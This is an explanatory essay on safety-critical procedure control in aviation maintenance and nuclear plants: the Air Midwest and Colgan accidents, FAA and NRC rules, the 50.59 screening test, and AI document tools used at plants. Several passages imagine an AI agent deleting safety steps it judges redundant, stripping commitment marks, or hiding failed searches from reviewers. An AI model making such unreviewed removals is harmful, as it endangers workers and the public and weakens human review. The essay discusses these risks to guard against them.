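The recorder step would probably have exposed the problem. It was meant to calibrate a sensor, but it required the mechanic to set the elevator to eight positions, and he could not have reached the first, 14° down. Like the engine-removal sequence that American changed, the step protected the aircraft in a way that its wording did not mention. If an AI agent had been asked to write the short tension-only procedure that these mechanics evidently wanted, it would have had good reason to leave the step out.

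The mechanic moved the controls from the cockpit afterwards, but nobody watched the elevator. The inspector moved the elevator by hand and judged its travel to be within limits, which the NTSB found could not have been true. In the full functional test the NTSB described, one person pushes the control wheel fully forward and then pulls it fully back, while another stands level with the tail and measures the elevator's travel against a marked board. The test would have shown 7° of travel where the manual required at least 14°.

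The pilots were unlikely to find the fault themselves. The control column still moved fully forward. The elevator was about 15 feet above the ground, and investigators who reproduced the fault saw no obvious difference from below. The aircraft made nine flights before the accident, and the crews who had just flown it reported nothing unusual.

### What comparing documents cannot show

The maintenance record for the Air Midwest job cited the correct section of the manual, described the operational check as normal, and had stamps from both the mechanic and the inspector. Someone comparing the record with the manual could not have known that the elevator moved only half as far as it should.

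The Colgan drawing was a different kind of problem because the manual itself was wrong. Comparing the airline's copy with Raytheon's would not have revealed the error, since both contained it. A careful reviewer could have noticed that the drawing didn't match the text or the arrow, but would then have needed the design documents or an actual drum to find out which was right.

The other cause of the Air Midwest accident shows the limits of comparison even more clearly. The pilots calculated that the aircraft's centre of gravity was at 37.8% on the standard scale, within the limit of 40%, but it was actually at about 45.5%. They had followed the airline's procedure, which used average weights for passengers and bags that agreed with the FAA's guidance. After the crash, the FAA had 15 airlines weigh their passengers and bags. Adults weighed on average almost 21 pounds more than the figure in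 the guidance, and every airline had to adjust at least one of its averages, by 5 to 25%. Checking an airline's figures against their source would not have revealed this propagated error; finding it required weighing passengers.

According to the NTSB, neither the limited elevator travel nor the load would have caused the loss of control without the other. Weighing the passengers or testing the elevator could therefore have prevented the accident.

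A functional test can catch such errors because it measures what the machine does. If the nose-up control moves the tab the wrong way, the aircraft fails the test, whether the cause was a bad drawing, a skipped step or a mechanic's slip. But the expected result has to come from a source other than the instructions being tested. If an AI agent writes both a procedure and its final test from the same faulty source, an incorrectly rigged aircraft may pass.

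Procedures also have to state the expected result of a check. At Colgan, people apparently did something close to "run the trim and see that it works." In February 2003, Raytheon added a step to the elevator procedure that required mechanics to move the control wheel and verify the elevator's travel in degrees. It published a trim test within 17 days of the Colgan accident and the corrected drawing in October, when the FAA ordered airlines to add both to their manuals. Issuing the test first was sensible because it could reveal reversed trim even if a mechanic was still using the old drawing.

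People still have to carry out the test. On 16 October 2003, the day after the FAA's order took effect, a third Beech 1900D had an incident on a CommutAir flight. The NTSB found that a mechanic had reinstalled the trim wheel incorrectly and had not done the test the order required.

A functional test also finds only faults that affect the function during the test. It would not have exposed the wheat litter at Los Alamos or a cracked DC-10 flange. It would work much better for the standby pump, as long as the procedure required the operator to run the pump after maintenance and confirm that it moved water. Such a test can look unnecessary because it nearly always passes, so organisations should not let an agent remove or weaken it without a separate review.

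### Who controls the instructions

The US rules are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 43.13(a) requires anyone who maintains an aircraft to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual or instructions, or other methods acceptable to the FAA. Under section 43.13(c), an airline's own maintenance manual is acceptable unless the FAA tells the airline otherwise. Section 121.367 makes the airline responsible for having its maintenance done according to that manual. Mechanics often work from task cards that the airline bases on the manufacturer's instructions, so one mistake by a manufacturer can reach many airlines.

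The FAA formally approves some of these documents and only accepts others. When a document needs approval, the airline or manufacturer submits it and the FAA either approves it or sends it back. An accepted document doesn't need formal approval, although the FAA can still object to it. Under Appendix H to Part 25, which covers large airliners, the FAA must approve the section of a manufacturer's instructions that sets mandatory limits, such as when to replace a part. Most ordinary maintenance steps are in the sections that the FAA only accepts.

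Approval is no guarantee of accuracy. The FAA had approved Air Midwest's weight procedures in 2001, but its inspector had not validated them first.

Section 121.369 requires the airline's manual to list work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly and so needs a second person's inspection. Section 121.371(c) prohibits people from inspecting their own work. The elevator adjustment was on Air Midwest's list. The inspector had not done the work himself, but he had taught the mechanic and agreed to the skipped steps, so he was partly checking his own judgement. The FAA investigated and found no violation. The NTSB asked the FAA to stop inspectors from signing off work they had taught the mechanic to do. The same concern applies to someone who helps an AI agent decide what to cut from a procedure and then reviews the result.

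Section 121.373 requires airlines to keep monitoring whether their maintenance programme works and to correct any weaknesses. In 2003 guidance, the FAA advised airlines to audit their manuals for accuracy and usability as part of this monitoring. Such monitoring is also the proper way to make a lasting change to a bad procedure. If the Huntington mechanics had reported that they never did the full elevator procedure for a tension adjustment, the airline could have asked Raytheon for a shorter one or explained why every step mattered.

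A mechanic who finds an error in a manual should report it to the airline's engineering or quality department. The airline can correct its own task card and ask the manufacturer to correct the manual. The manufacturer can issue a temporary revision before the next full edition, as Raytheon did, and the FAA can make a correction compulsory if it is needed for safety. Mechanics can also use confidential or voluntary reporting schemes, including one run by NASA.

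Many mechanics evidently don't report problems. In a 2002 survey by Chaparro and Groff, which the NTSB cites, only 18% of mechanics thought their manual described the best way to do a job, and 62% had used a method they considered better than the written one. An airline can't find out whether these methods are improvements or hazards if mechanics don't report them.

### Research on faulty manuals

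*Technical Documentation Challenges in Aviation Maintenance* (Avers, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2012 FAA workshop on maintenance documents, attended by 28 specialists from government, airlines, manufacturers and repair companies. Participants said that about 35% of recent voluntary safety reports at US Airways concerned paperwork, and that 10% of reports led to a change in it. A repair company's president described an Airbus A320 that left the runway after someone had cross-wired its anti-skid system. The mechanic's instructions contained 73 references to other material, which weighed more than six pounds when printed. AI search tools could now gather those references quickly, but the final test of the anti-skid system was also inadequate.

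Nearly 64% of 14,267 maintenance reports to NASA between 2001 and 2011 involved documents or procedures. This is the most quoted figure, and the FAA also used it in its research plans. It shows that the problem is common, but not how often manuals are wrong. The category includes both mechanics misled by a bad drawing and mechanics who ignored a good procedure, and people chose which incidents to report.

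FAA staff at the workshop had different impressions of how often the documents were wrong. The inspector responsible for Delta said that they were seldom incorrect and that mechanics often noticed slight errors. Lynn Pierce, from an office that reviews manufacturers' instructions, said that reviewers found errors in almost every project. Both could be right if reviewers remove many errors before mechanics see the text. But Pierce's office handled 1,200 sets of instructions a year, some longer than 5,000 pages, and reviewed nearly all of them at a desk with little or no validation, so it would have had trouble finding instructions that read well but did not work on the aircraft.

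The participants ranked ten actions for industry and government:

1. Work out how much documentation problems cost.
2. Develop ways to measure the quality of documents.
3. Use voluntary reports to find specific faults.
4. Give FAA reviewers better guidance.
5. Record more detail about documents when investigating incidents.
6. Link manuals, task cards and parts catalogues more closely.
7. Let approved companies sign off more of their own documents.
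8. Make manuals easier to use and obtain, and train people to use them.
9. Require organisations to fix known problems.
10. Bring together document specialists from companies and government.

Cost came first because participants thought companies would invest in better documents if they knew how much bad ones cost them. The seventh item, delegation, would shorten delays, but Pierce said it had already moved the office away from reading the technical details and towards auditing companies' processes. None of the ten headings calls for trying out instructions on an aircraft, although the discussion of the eighth acknowledges that manufacturers had not validated some procedures well enough.

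This later received more attention. In AviationPros' *Improving Communication about Technical Publications* (2014), Bill Johnson, the FAA's chief adviser on human factors in maintenance, previewed recommendations from a joint government and industry group. Mechanics had complained that they didn't know whom to call and that corrections took too long, while manufacturers said they got too little useful feedback. The group was expected to recommend faster replies and a clear format for reports, and to ask manufacturers to validate complicated instructions with airlines in the conditions where mechanics would use them.

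Johnson reported that an FAA survey in May 2014 still found documentation to be a leading problem, and that mechanics failed to follow written instructions every day. The NTSB had repeated some of its 2004 recommendations on training and human error in 2010, and one of them again in 2013. Validation with an airline seems the most promising of the 2014 proposals for errors like the one in the Colgan manual. A mechanic trying out the cable chapter on a real Beech 1900D could have compared the drum with the drawing, and would have reached the end of the chapter without finding an instruction to test the trim.

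## Nuclear power plants: how a procedure change is screened, checked and traced

Either nobody tried out the Beech 1900D cable chapter on a real aircraft, or the trial wasn't thorough enough to reveal the backwards drum. Nuclear plants have had to try out their emergency procedures since the 1980s. US plants also apply a legal test to decide whether a procedure change needs the regulator's permission, and they record the reasons for the steps that matter most in an accident. NRC inspectors still found many faults in the results.

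### Three Mile Island and the new emergency procedures

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators saw a high water level in a tank connected to the reactor, thought there was too much water, and cut back the emergency water supply. About half of the core melted.

At the time, each emergency procedure dealt with a particular accident, so operators had to work out what had gone wrong before they could choose the right procedure. This worked poorly when the instruments were misleading. After the accident, the industry moved to symptom-based procedures, which start from instrument readings and tell operators how to maintain a few essential functions, such as cooling the core, whatever the cause. Nuclear Engineering International explains that the versions for boiling-water reactors are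 not limited to accidents that risk assessments or computer calculations predict. Operators can therefore use them in accidents that analysts considered very unlikely.

Editing the old emergency operating procedures a line at a time was not enough, so plants had to write new ones. The NRC described how to write them in *Guidelines for the Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures* (NUREG-0899, 1982).

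### From a guideline to a control-room step

The work began with owners' groups, associations of companies that run the same type of reactor, which analysed how the reactor would behave in an accident and wrote generic technical guidelines. Each plant turned these into plant-specific guidelines by adding its own equipment and limits. A writer's guide then standardised the wording and layout, so that an operator under stress would not have to adjust to a different style on every page. After drafting, the plant verified and validated the procedures and trained its operators to use them.

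Suppose a generic guideline requires operators to stop certain pumps when reactor pressure falls below a value that each plant must calculate. (The figures are invented.) The analysis at one plant shows that the pumps must stop by 1,350 psi. Its pressure gauge could read up to 50 psi too high in the heat and steam of an accident, so the procedure sets the limit at 1,400 psi. The writer also adds the gauge's exact label.

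Verification should confirm that the number includes the allowance and that the label matches the control panel. Validation should show whether a crew notices the reading and stops the pumps in time. A simulator is best for this because it puts the crew under time pressure, but it usually covers only the control room. For a valve elsewhere in the plant, someone has to walk to it and check that an operator could reach and turn it. Simulators also reproduce only the faults their programmers included, so a crew could complete the shortened pump procedure perfectly on one that doesn't model trapped air.

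Years later, someone comparing the two documents finds 1,350 in the analysis and 1,400 in the procedure. The difference is the allowance for the gauge, but it looks like an obvious mistake, and an AI agent asked to find inconsistencies could well suggest changing the procedure to 1,350.

Two kinds of record help prevent edits made without knowing the reason for a step. The owners' groups issued background documents that give the purpose of each step in the generic guidelines and the analysis behind it, so an editor who doesn't see the point of a step can look it up. Where a plant's procedure differs from the generic guideline, the writer records the difference and the reason for it. For example, the plant may lack a piece of equipment or may need to do two steps in the opposite order. An editor who wants to make the procedure match those of other plants can then see why it differs.

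Both records depend on somebody keeping the links intact. If the background document refers to steps by number, an edit that shortens a procedure from six steps to four leaves some explanations attached to the wrong step. This is easy to avoid by giving each step an identifier that doesn't change when the step moves. An AI agent would benefit even more than a person, because it could automatically retrieve the right explanation before editing the step.

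### What the inspectors found

The NRC at first concentrated on whether plants had followed the process for writing their new procedures. In June 1986, its staff prepared instructions for inspecting how well plants were keeping their commitments about that process. In early 1988, the NRC suspended this programme and told inspectors to concentrate on whether the procedures were technically adequate and usable. The change was sensible because a plant could have a good writer's guide and a validation programme on paper and still produce a step that nobody could carry out.

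Inspectors at Wolf Creek in Kansas spent just over three weeks checking that the emergency procedures were technically correct and that operators could carry them out with the existing equipment, controls and instruments (NRC, 1988). At Crystal River 3 in Florida, the NRC found numerous technical and human-factors deficiencies, but the inspectors still judged the procedures adequate for the plant to keep running. A technical deficiency is an error such as a wrong limit, while a human-factors deficiency is a correct instruction that people are likely to misread or struggle to follow.

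The NRC published the lessons of its March to October 1988 inspections in NUREG-1358. Inspectors repeatedly found weak verification and validation, and departures from the generic guidelines that plants had not properly justified in writing. Without a written justification, a later editor cannot tell whether a difference is deliberate or a mistake, even if the step is correct.

The NRC later sent inspectors back to some plants. In August 1990, a team went to McGuire in North Carolina to check that the plant had corrected the faults found earlier. A month later, the NRC used the lessons from 1988 as criteria for inspecting San Onofre Unit 1 in California. NRC (1992) reported that inspectors still found problems between October 1988 and September 1991, up to nine years after NUREG-0899.

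These findings show that a plant can complete every stage on the list and still have numerous faults for a small team to find in two or three weeks. The plants had replaced whole sets of procedures at once, so the findings don't show how often a single revision introduces an error. A company that plans to put AI edits through "verification and validation" could also complete every stage and still have faulty procedures. An auditor therefore needs to try some of the edited procedures, as well as confirm that the checks took place.

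Rarely used documents are especially likely to be neglected. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC inspected the guidelines that staff at all 104 operating US reactors would use if an accident had already damaged the core. The NRC thought the plants were safe overall, but many needed to do more to train their staff or keep the guidelines up to date (ENEWSPF, 2011).

### The quality rules in Appendix B

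The legal basis for most of these controls is Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It dates from 1970 and sets 18 quality assurance criteria for equipment that has a safety function and for the work people do on it.

Criterion V requires plants to have suitable written procedures for work that affects quality, and to follow them. The procedures must include acceptance criteria so that workers can tell whether important work has succeeded. An instruction to run the trim and see that it works, roughly as in the Colgan Air case, would be hard to defend under this rule.

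Criterion VI covers document control. Authorised people must review and approve each change, and the new version must reach the place where people do the work. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the organisations that reviewed the original document must also review any changes, unless the plant designates another organisation. This helps prevent the reason for a step from being lost, because the department that insisted on the step gets a chance to object to its removal. But it only helps if the right departments were included in the first review. At Los Alamos, nobody had to review the chemistry, so sending the change back to the same departments would not have helped.

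Criterion III requires plants to translate the design correctly into procedures and to have people other than the original designers check the design. The checkers may work for the same organisation. The rule was clearly written with people in mind, and it doesn't specify whether a second copy of the same AI model would count as someone other than the designer. It probably shouldn't, because two copies are likely to miss the same errors.

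Criterion XVI, on corrective action, requires a plant to promptly identify and correct anything that harms quality. If the problem is significant, the plant must also find its cause and prevent the problem from recurring.

### When a change needs permission

A plant makes far too many changes for the NRC to approve each one, so Section 50.59 of the same regulations defines which changes the plant may make on its own. The test refers to the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant's design and shows how it would cope with certain accidents.

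The rule covers procedures that contain information from this report, including how operators control equipment and how quickly the analysis assumes they will act. Removing something from a procedure counts as a change if it affects what the equipment is designed to do, how people operate it, or the analysis showing that it will work. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives the full text. A plant needs the NRC's approval in advance if a change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits that form part of the licence, or if it would do any of the following:

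1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. make a new type of accident possible;
6. make it possible for important safety equipment to malfunction with a new result;
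7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
8. depart from a method of analysis that the report uses to show the plant is safe.

Plants generally rely on NEI 96-07, a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000) endorsed it. The guide divides the work into three stages. The plant first asks whether section 50.59 applies, since other rules govern some kinds of change. It then screens the change by asking whether it could adversely affect a design function or the way people perform or control that function. If the change could have any adverse effect of this kind, however small, the plant evaluates it against the eight criteria.

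### One change, worked through

The plant and the figures in this example are invented, apart from the 25 rem dose limit and the 10% rule. In many reactors, thin tubes separate the radioactive water that cools the core from the clean water that is boiled to make steam. If a tube breaks, radioactive material can escape outdoors until operators isolate the damaged steam generator. The plant's safety analysis assumes that they do this within 15 minutes, and its slowest crew takes 14 minutes on the simulator.

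A procedure writer moves two instrument checks ahead of the isolation steps so that operators can do all their checks at one panel. The edit doesn't remove or reword anything. On the simulator, the slowest crew now takes 17 minutes.

The rule applies because the safety analysis report contains the 15-minute assumption. The change fails the screen because the crew performs an important action later than before, so the plant has to evaluate the change.

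Most of the criteria are easy to answer. The order of the steps doesn't make tubes more likely to break, change how the equipment fails, or create a new type of accident. The barrier limits stay the same. The analysts can rerun their existing calculation with a longer time, so the method doesn't change either.

That leaves the consequences of the accident. NEI 96-07 treats an increase in dose as minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, provided the result also stays within the NRC's guideline for that type of accident. If the current dose is 10 rem and the limit is 25, the gap is 15 rem and the plant may add 1.5. Assume that the dose rises in proportion to the time:

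| Time to isolate | Calculated dose | Within 11.5 rem? | NRC approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10.0 rem | Yes | No |
| 17 minutes | 11.3 rem | Yes | No |
| 18 minutes | 12.0 rem | No | Yes |

At 17 minutes, the plant may make the change without asking the NRC first. It must document the evaluation, correct the assumption in its safety analysis report and include a summary in a report it sends to the NRC at least every two years. The evaluation determines only who has to approve the change, and a sensible manager might still reject it because a tidier sequence doesn't justify a larger release.

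The outcome depended heavily on the simulator run. Someone who compared the two versions only on paper would have found the same steps in a different order and could easily have screened the change out as editorial. An AI agent could make the same mistake, particularly if it was told its job was to improve the layout.

The pump edit might also pass the screen. A safety analysis report is likely to include the pump's flow rate and automatic start, but less likely to include how long an operator vents it after maintenance. A screener who knew about the wrecked seals would see that the edit clearly affects whether the pump works and that the second criterion applies. Copying the edit to pumps that back each other up would make the sixth criterion relevant too, because the pumps could then all fail together.

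### How small changes add up

The rule has two weaknesses that matter for a document that many people, or a busy agent, will edit over the years.

The baseline for the test moves with each edit. The safety analysis report, for this purpose, includes the results of earlier evaluations, even if the plant has not yet published the updated version. In the example, the next edit starts from the new dose and may use up another 10% of what remains. If five edits in a row each took the full allowance, the calculated dose would rise from 10 to about 16 rem (25 − 15 × 0.9^5) without any of them needing approval. This is a numerical form of silent drift. It does leave a trail, since each step requires a written evaluation, and the allowance shrinks every time. But a reviewer has to go back to the original analysis to see the total.

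The other weakness is that a plant has to keep records of changes to its procedures for only five years, whereas it must keep records of changes to its equipment until the licence ends. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the NRC as saying that most US reactors are already running beyond 40 years. A plant could therefore lawfully delete its record of why a procedure was changed decades before people stop using the procedure. Storage is cheap enough that plants have little excuse for doing so, and deleting the record would prevent an AI agent from consulting it later.

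### Steps that carry a promise

Some procedure steps exist because the plant's owner promised them to the regulator, often after an inspection or an incident. Crystal River's owner, for instance, made a commitment to the NRC in response to faults that NRC inspectors found.

Plants commonly mark such a step with a symbol or reference number in the margin or at the end of the line. The number refers to a register entry containing the original letter and the exact promise. Before changing the step, a writer has to check the entry to see whether the new wording still keeps the promise. If it doesn't, the plant needs to justify the change and may have to tell the NRC. The mark alerts writers to make this check even if they don't know why the step matters.

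This would be easy to extend to AI editing. Software could block any edit to a marked step, or accept one only with the register entry attached. It would also need to protect the marks themselves, because an agent asked to make a page more readable might reasonably treat them as clutter.

The marks do not cover steps like the ten-minute hold in the pump procedure, which the plant added after its own bad experience and not to meet a commitment to the NRC. A plant that marks only its commitments protects the steps that could get it into trouble with the NRC, but it may miss steps that prevent pump damage. Also marking steps that came from past failures would take little extra work.

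### A card on the control-room wall

These controls depend on people working from the controlled document. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Special Inspections* describes a case at a boiling-water reactor where operators did not. They shut the reactor down by hand when the water in the suppression pool, which absorbs steam released from the reactor, reached 95°F. They were following instructions on a "hard card", a single page of warnings posted in the control room. NRC inspectors learned that nobody had done the required review of the card before posting it, and that it contradicted the plant's properly reviewed and approved emergency procedures.

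Shutting down is usually the cautious choice, but a card that wrongly told operators to keep running would have looked just as official. Checking the approved procedures would not have revealed the card's error. The card is the closest human equivalent of an AI assistant's summary because it is short, convenient and right in front of the operator, while the approved text is somewhere else.

After taking down the card, a plant investigating an error like this looks for the extent of condition, meaning other places with the same fault, and the extent of cause, meaning other faults that the same weakness could have produced. To find the extent of condition here, investigators would compare every card, label and note posted around the plant with the approved procedures. To find the extent of cause, they would ask how somebody could post instructions in a control room without review, and whether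 the same gap had let through, say, an unofficial spreadsheet or training handout.

The two searches would also differ for an AI edit. If a plant discovered that an agent had removed the hold from one pump procedure, a search for other missing holds would find only errors of the same kind. Investigators would also need to review everything the agent had edited under similar instructions, including changes to warnings or the order of steps. A complete log of the agent's work would make this second search much quicker.

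As in the return visit to McGuire, somebody also has to go back later and check that the correction worked, because a plant can close the paperwork on a problem without solving it.

### The cost, and the pressure to simplify

Based on the IAEA's 1998 figures, keeping up with procedure changes takes roughly 12 to 23 full-time staff at a typical plant. Simulator sessions and full evaluations add to that work, and requests pile up if a plant is short of staff. AI help with 50.59 paperwork could shorten the queue, but it also makes it easier to approve more changes with less thought.

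There has long been pressure to make the rules lighter. Before 1999, section 50.59 required approval for changes that raised an "unreviewed safety question" (Federal Register, 1999). Under that wording, even a tiny increase in the probability of an accident could require approval, and plants applied the test inconsistently. The 1999 revision added the word "minimal" to fix this. This seems reasonable, since a regulator who has to read about trivial changes has less time for serious ones.

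In July 2026, the NRC proposed going further. The agency quoted its chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the new rule "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates net savings of $1.86 billion for the agency and the industry, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7% a year. That estimate covers more than 500 pages of proposals, most of them unrelated to procedures.

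The proposal also repeats complaints that Appendix B is inflexible, has had no substantive update since 1970 and does not explicitly address software. In response, the NRC proposes an optional alternative, Appendix T, which includes requirements for software and gives plants more freedom to match the controls to the risk. Only new plants that copy a design already built and operated could use it, so existing plants would stay with Appendix B. Plants using Appendix T would still have to translate the design correctly into procedures.

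The proposed change to section 50.59 matters more for existing plants. They could use a numerical risk model to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase under the first two criteria. They would also have to maintain their safety margins and layers of protection, and the other six criteria would still apply. Comments closed on 31 August. The proposal was evidently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor-rule change completed under the executive order behind this work.

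Numbers could well improve some decisions, because two engineers can disagree indefinitely about whether an increase is "minimal". The NRC would accept a model only if it fully covers the proposed change, and for small procedure edits this condition will be harder to meet than it sounds. A typical model bases a standby pump's probability of failing to start largely on how such pumps have performed. The pump in the example has performed well under a procedure that includes a ten-minute hold. If an agent deletes the hold, the model's probability stays the same until someone thinks to change it.

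## AI tools now handling nuclear and aircraft maintenance documents

People who write and screen nuclear procedures increasingly have AI tools to help them. In October 2026, the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that AI was offered for use in operations at nearly all of the 94 US reactors that year, and accepted at most of them. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the article as saying that two suppliers' language models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

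This is reassuring about the controls, but a tool that helps write a procedure can still affect a plant through the operators who follow it. It therefore matters how close each tool comes to changing the text.

| Tool | Status in late 2026 | What it does | Degree of AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron, at Diablo Canyon | Installed | Searches the plant's own records | Finding text |
| NIVA | Available to all US plants | Answers questions from industry documents | Finding text and paraphrasing it |
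| Southern Nuclear's Copilot agents | In use | Find past events and safety rules, help draft improvement plans | Finding text, drafting on request |
| Nuclearn's platform | In use, with 50.59 work on offer | Searches records and drafts regulatory assessments | Finding text, drafting on request |
| Idaho National Laboratory's converter | Research | Turns paper procedures into structured data | Drafting on request |
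| Korean reactor agent | Research, on a simulator | Writes a new procedure modelled on a manual | Drafting on request |
| Aircraft maintenance search | Research | Finds the right task in a certified manual | Finding text |

As their developers describe them, none of these tools proposes edits to controlled procedures without being asked, and none publishes edits. Some plant or airline may still allow either practice without disclosing it, since companies have little reason to advertise how they draft their procedures.

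### Searching the records

The startup Atomic Canyon announced in November 2024 that it would install its Neutron system at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. Utility Dive reported that the rollout would begin in early 2025. The system converts scanned pages into text, finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The plant's owner hoped to cut searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM.

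Atomic Canyon trained its search models on 53 million pages of NRC data at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The laboratory says the models are meant to search documents that include plant procedures and maintenance records. The training should help the software recognise nuclear terms and abbreviations. The software can't determine from this training which revision of a Diablo Canyon procedure is current, so the plant still has to keep superseded copies out of the search.

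Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, which covers guidance and reports from across the industry, in August 2026. Plants tested it for six months, according to World Nuclear News, which lists Constellation Energy, the operator of 21 reactors, among the early users. NIVA has two assistants. One answers questions about regulations and standards, and the other searches for relevant past events and lets the user chat about them.

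The second assistant could help a procedure writer learn that a routine-looking step exists because of an accident at another plant. It would be less useful for the invented pump procedure, because the reason for the ten-minute hold is in the plant's own basis document. The writer would need a system like Neutron, which can search a plant's files, to find that reason.

Both NIVA assistants can answer in their own words, so a worker may rely on a paraphrase. Atomic Canyon also planned to begin testing a troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026. Depending on its design, this tool could closely resemble the agent at Amazon Web Services, which advised engineers on each new fault.

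Southern Nuclear, which runs plants in the southeastern US, has built its own agents with Microsoft Copilot. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes one that finds past events and another that finds safety procedures. Work planners can use the second to decide what safety information to put in a work package, the set of documents a technician takes to a job. If the agent misses a warning, the technician's papers could lack it even though nobody edited a procedure.

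Burkett works for the company and gives no error rates. The article mentions more than 850 active Copilot users. Copilot is a general-purpose assistant, so any of them could presumably paste in a few procedure steps and ask for a clearer version. Burkett does not report anyone doing this, but a plant that wants to control AI drafting has to consider general office software as well as specialised nuclear tools.

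### Automating the 50.59 screen

Nuclearn, a company in Arizona, wants to automate parts of the 50.59 process, which determines whether a plant needs the NRC's permission for a change. In the presentation *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)*, Fox, the company's chief executive, says its products are in use at more than 65 reactors worldwide. IEEE Spectrum reported more than 65 US partners. Both figures come from Nuclearn and may refer to different things.

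Fox considers AI ready to decide whether section 50.59 applies to a change and to screen the change for adverse effects. He regards AI as a research aid for the full evaluation against the eight criteria, because it is hard to make a model as rigorous as an experienced engineer. Evaluations can also depend on engineering calculations and unwritten knowledge.

The early stages settle most cases, so this division of labour is less cautious than it seems. Fox's figures suggest that a plant makes about 100 decisions on whether the rule applies and 10 screenings for every full evaluation. If AI handled the first two stages, it would largely decide about 99 of every 100 changes. When a screener wrongly finds no adverse effect, the process ends and no engineer goes through the eight criteria.

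Nuclearn's system divides the work into small questions. Deciding whether the rule applies takes more than 20 steps and 80 requests to a language model. One agent looks up the plant's operating limits, another searches the safety analysis report, a third assesses the technical content and a fourth looks for oversights. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and a reviewer can check each answer instead of only a single conclusion. However, the fourth agent is not independent in the usual sense if it relies on the same models and search as the others. If the search missed the document that explains the pump hold, all four agents could classify removing the hold as harmless.

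Fox argues that giving a general model the right documents is not good enough. In his example screening, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, listed four screening questions when the industry's guide has two. This is weaker evidence than Fox suggests. The model asked about adverse effects on equipment and procedures, changes to methods of analysis, and new tests or experiments, all of which section 50.59 covers. The example also shows only the questions, so it doesn't establish that the model would have reached the wrong decision. Fox answers "Maybe" to whether the technical rigour of Nuclearn's own system is satisfactory, and he gives no accuracy figures for it.

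### Five retrieval failures

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, have published more specific evidence of what can go wrong. In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025) tested a retrieval system meant to help engineers write applications to run a reactor at higher power. They tested it on 20 documents (6,662 pages) for the Farley plant in Alabama and checked its answers against an application the plant had already written.

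The table gives the researchers' five examples. The containment is the strong building around the reactor, and psig means pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. The last column is an inference, since the researchers were not drafting procedures.

| Failure | What happened | Possible effect on a procedure draft |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | The system gave the containment's design pressure as 55 psig, from a generic document. Farley's is 54. | A limit that belongs to another plant |
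| Misread document | It gave the correct 54 psig but cited a table that does not contain the figure. | A limit that a reviewer cannot trace to its source |
| Training knowledge used instead of documents | The search found nothing relevant, but the model correctly explained what the containment's water sprays do. | A step that suits a typical plant, with no source for this one |
| Invented fact | The model expanded MSLB, "main steam line break", as "Minor Stationary Leak". | Emergency steps that appear to be for a small leak |
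| No answer | The model did not know what MSLB meant, although the documents explained it. | A missing definition or caution |

The model's main answer was correct in three of these cases. It gave the right pressure but cited the wrong table, and it was right about the sprays both when it relied on its training and when it invented the minor leak. A test that scored only the main answer would have missed these failures.

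The wrong pressure is probably the most instructive example. The generic document had 55 in square brackets, which likely meant that each plant should substitute its own number. A reviewer who opened the cited document would find 55 there and could easily approve the draft. To catch the error, the reviewer has to ask whether the document applies to Farley. Software could help by always ranking plant-specific documents above generic ones and never copying a bracketed number into a procedure.

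When a person asks a question, failing to answer is the least harmful outcome, because the person knows to look elsewhere. A failed search could do more harm when an agent is drafting a procedure. An agent that searches for cautions about a pump and finds none may write the procedure without any, and the finished page won't show that the search failed. An agent should therefore submit a list of its unsuccessful searches with each draft. Mapes and colleagues suggested adding an ordinary text search, which would have found the abbreviation.

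These examples came from Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, and the researchers chose them to illustrate types of failure, so they don't show how often each type occurs. One query was a fragment, "Peak design pressure containment", and the researchers acknowledged that a better prompt would have avoided that failure. The best models of late 2026 would be much less likely to invent a meaning for a common abbreviation. But the researchers used a small model so they could run it locally and avoid sending sensitive documents to the cloud, and plants may choose smaller models for the same reason. Even a better model would not help much if the search gave it only the generic document.

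The laboratory tested stronger models later that year. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025) found that the best models reached accuracies as high as 100% but typically took eight minutes per question. They also gave wrong answers after slight changes to the prompt's wording. Two procedure writers could therefore ask for the same limit in different words and get different numbers. Asking an important question in several ways and comparing the answers would reveal some of these errors.

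None of the smaller models scored above 60% on a set of 450 questions. Further training on relevant documents improved drafts of applications to the NRC, but retrieval did not. This suggests that access to the right documents may not be enough for a model to write a good draft. Access is still necessary because it lets a reviewer trace a number to a page, which isn't possible when the number comes from the model's training.

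### From paper procedures to structured data

Idaho National Laboratory is also working on digitizing procedures, which many plants still keep on paper or as document files that a computer can display but can't easily follow. The laboratory's earlier software, *OPENS*, does this with a four-stage algorithm. Kim, Ulrich and colleagues, in *Structured Digitization of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Procedures Using Large Language Models*, used a language model instead because real procedures have complicated layouts, inconsistent formatting and steps nested several levels deep.

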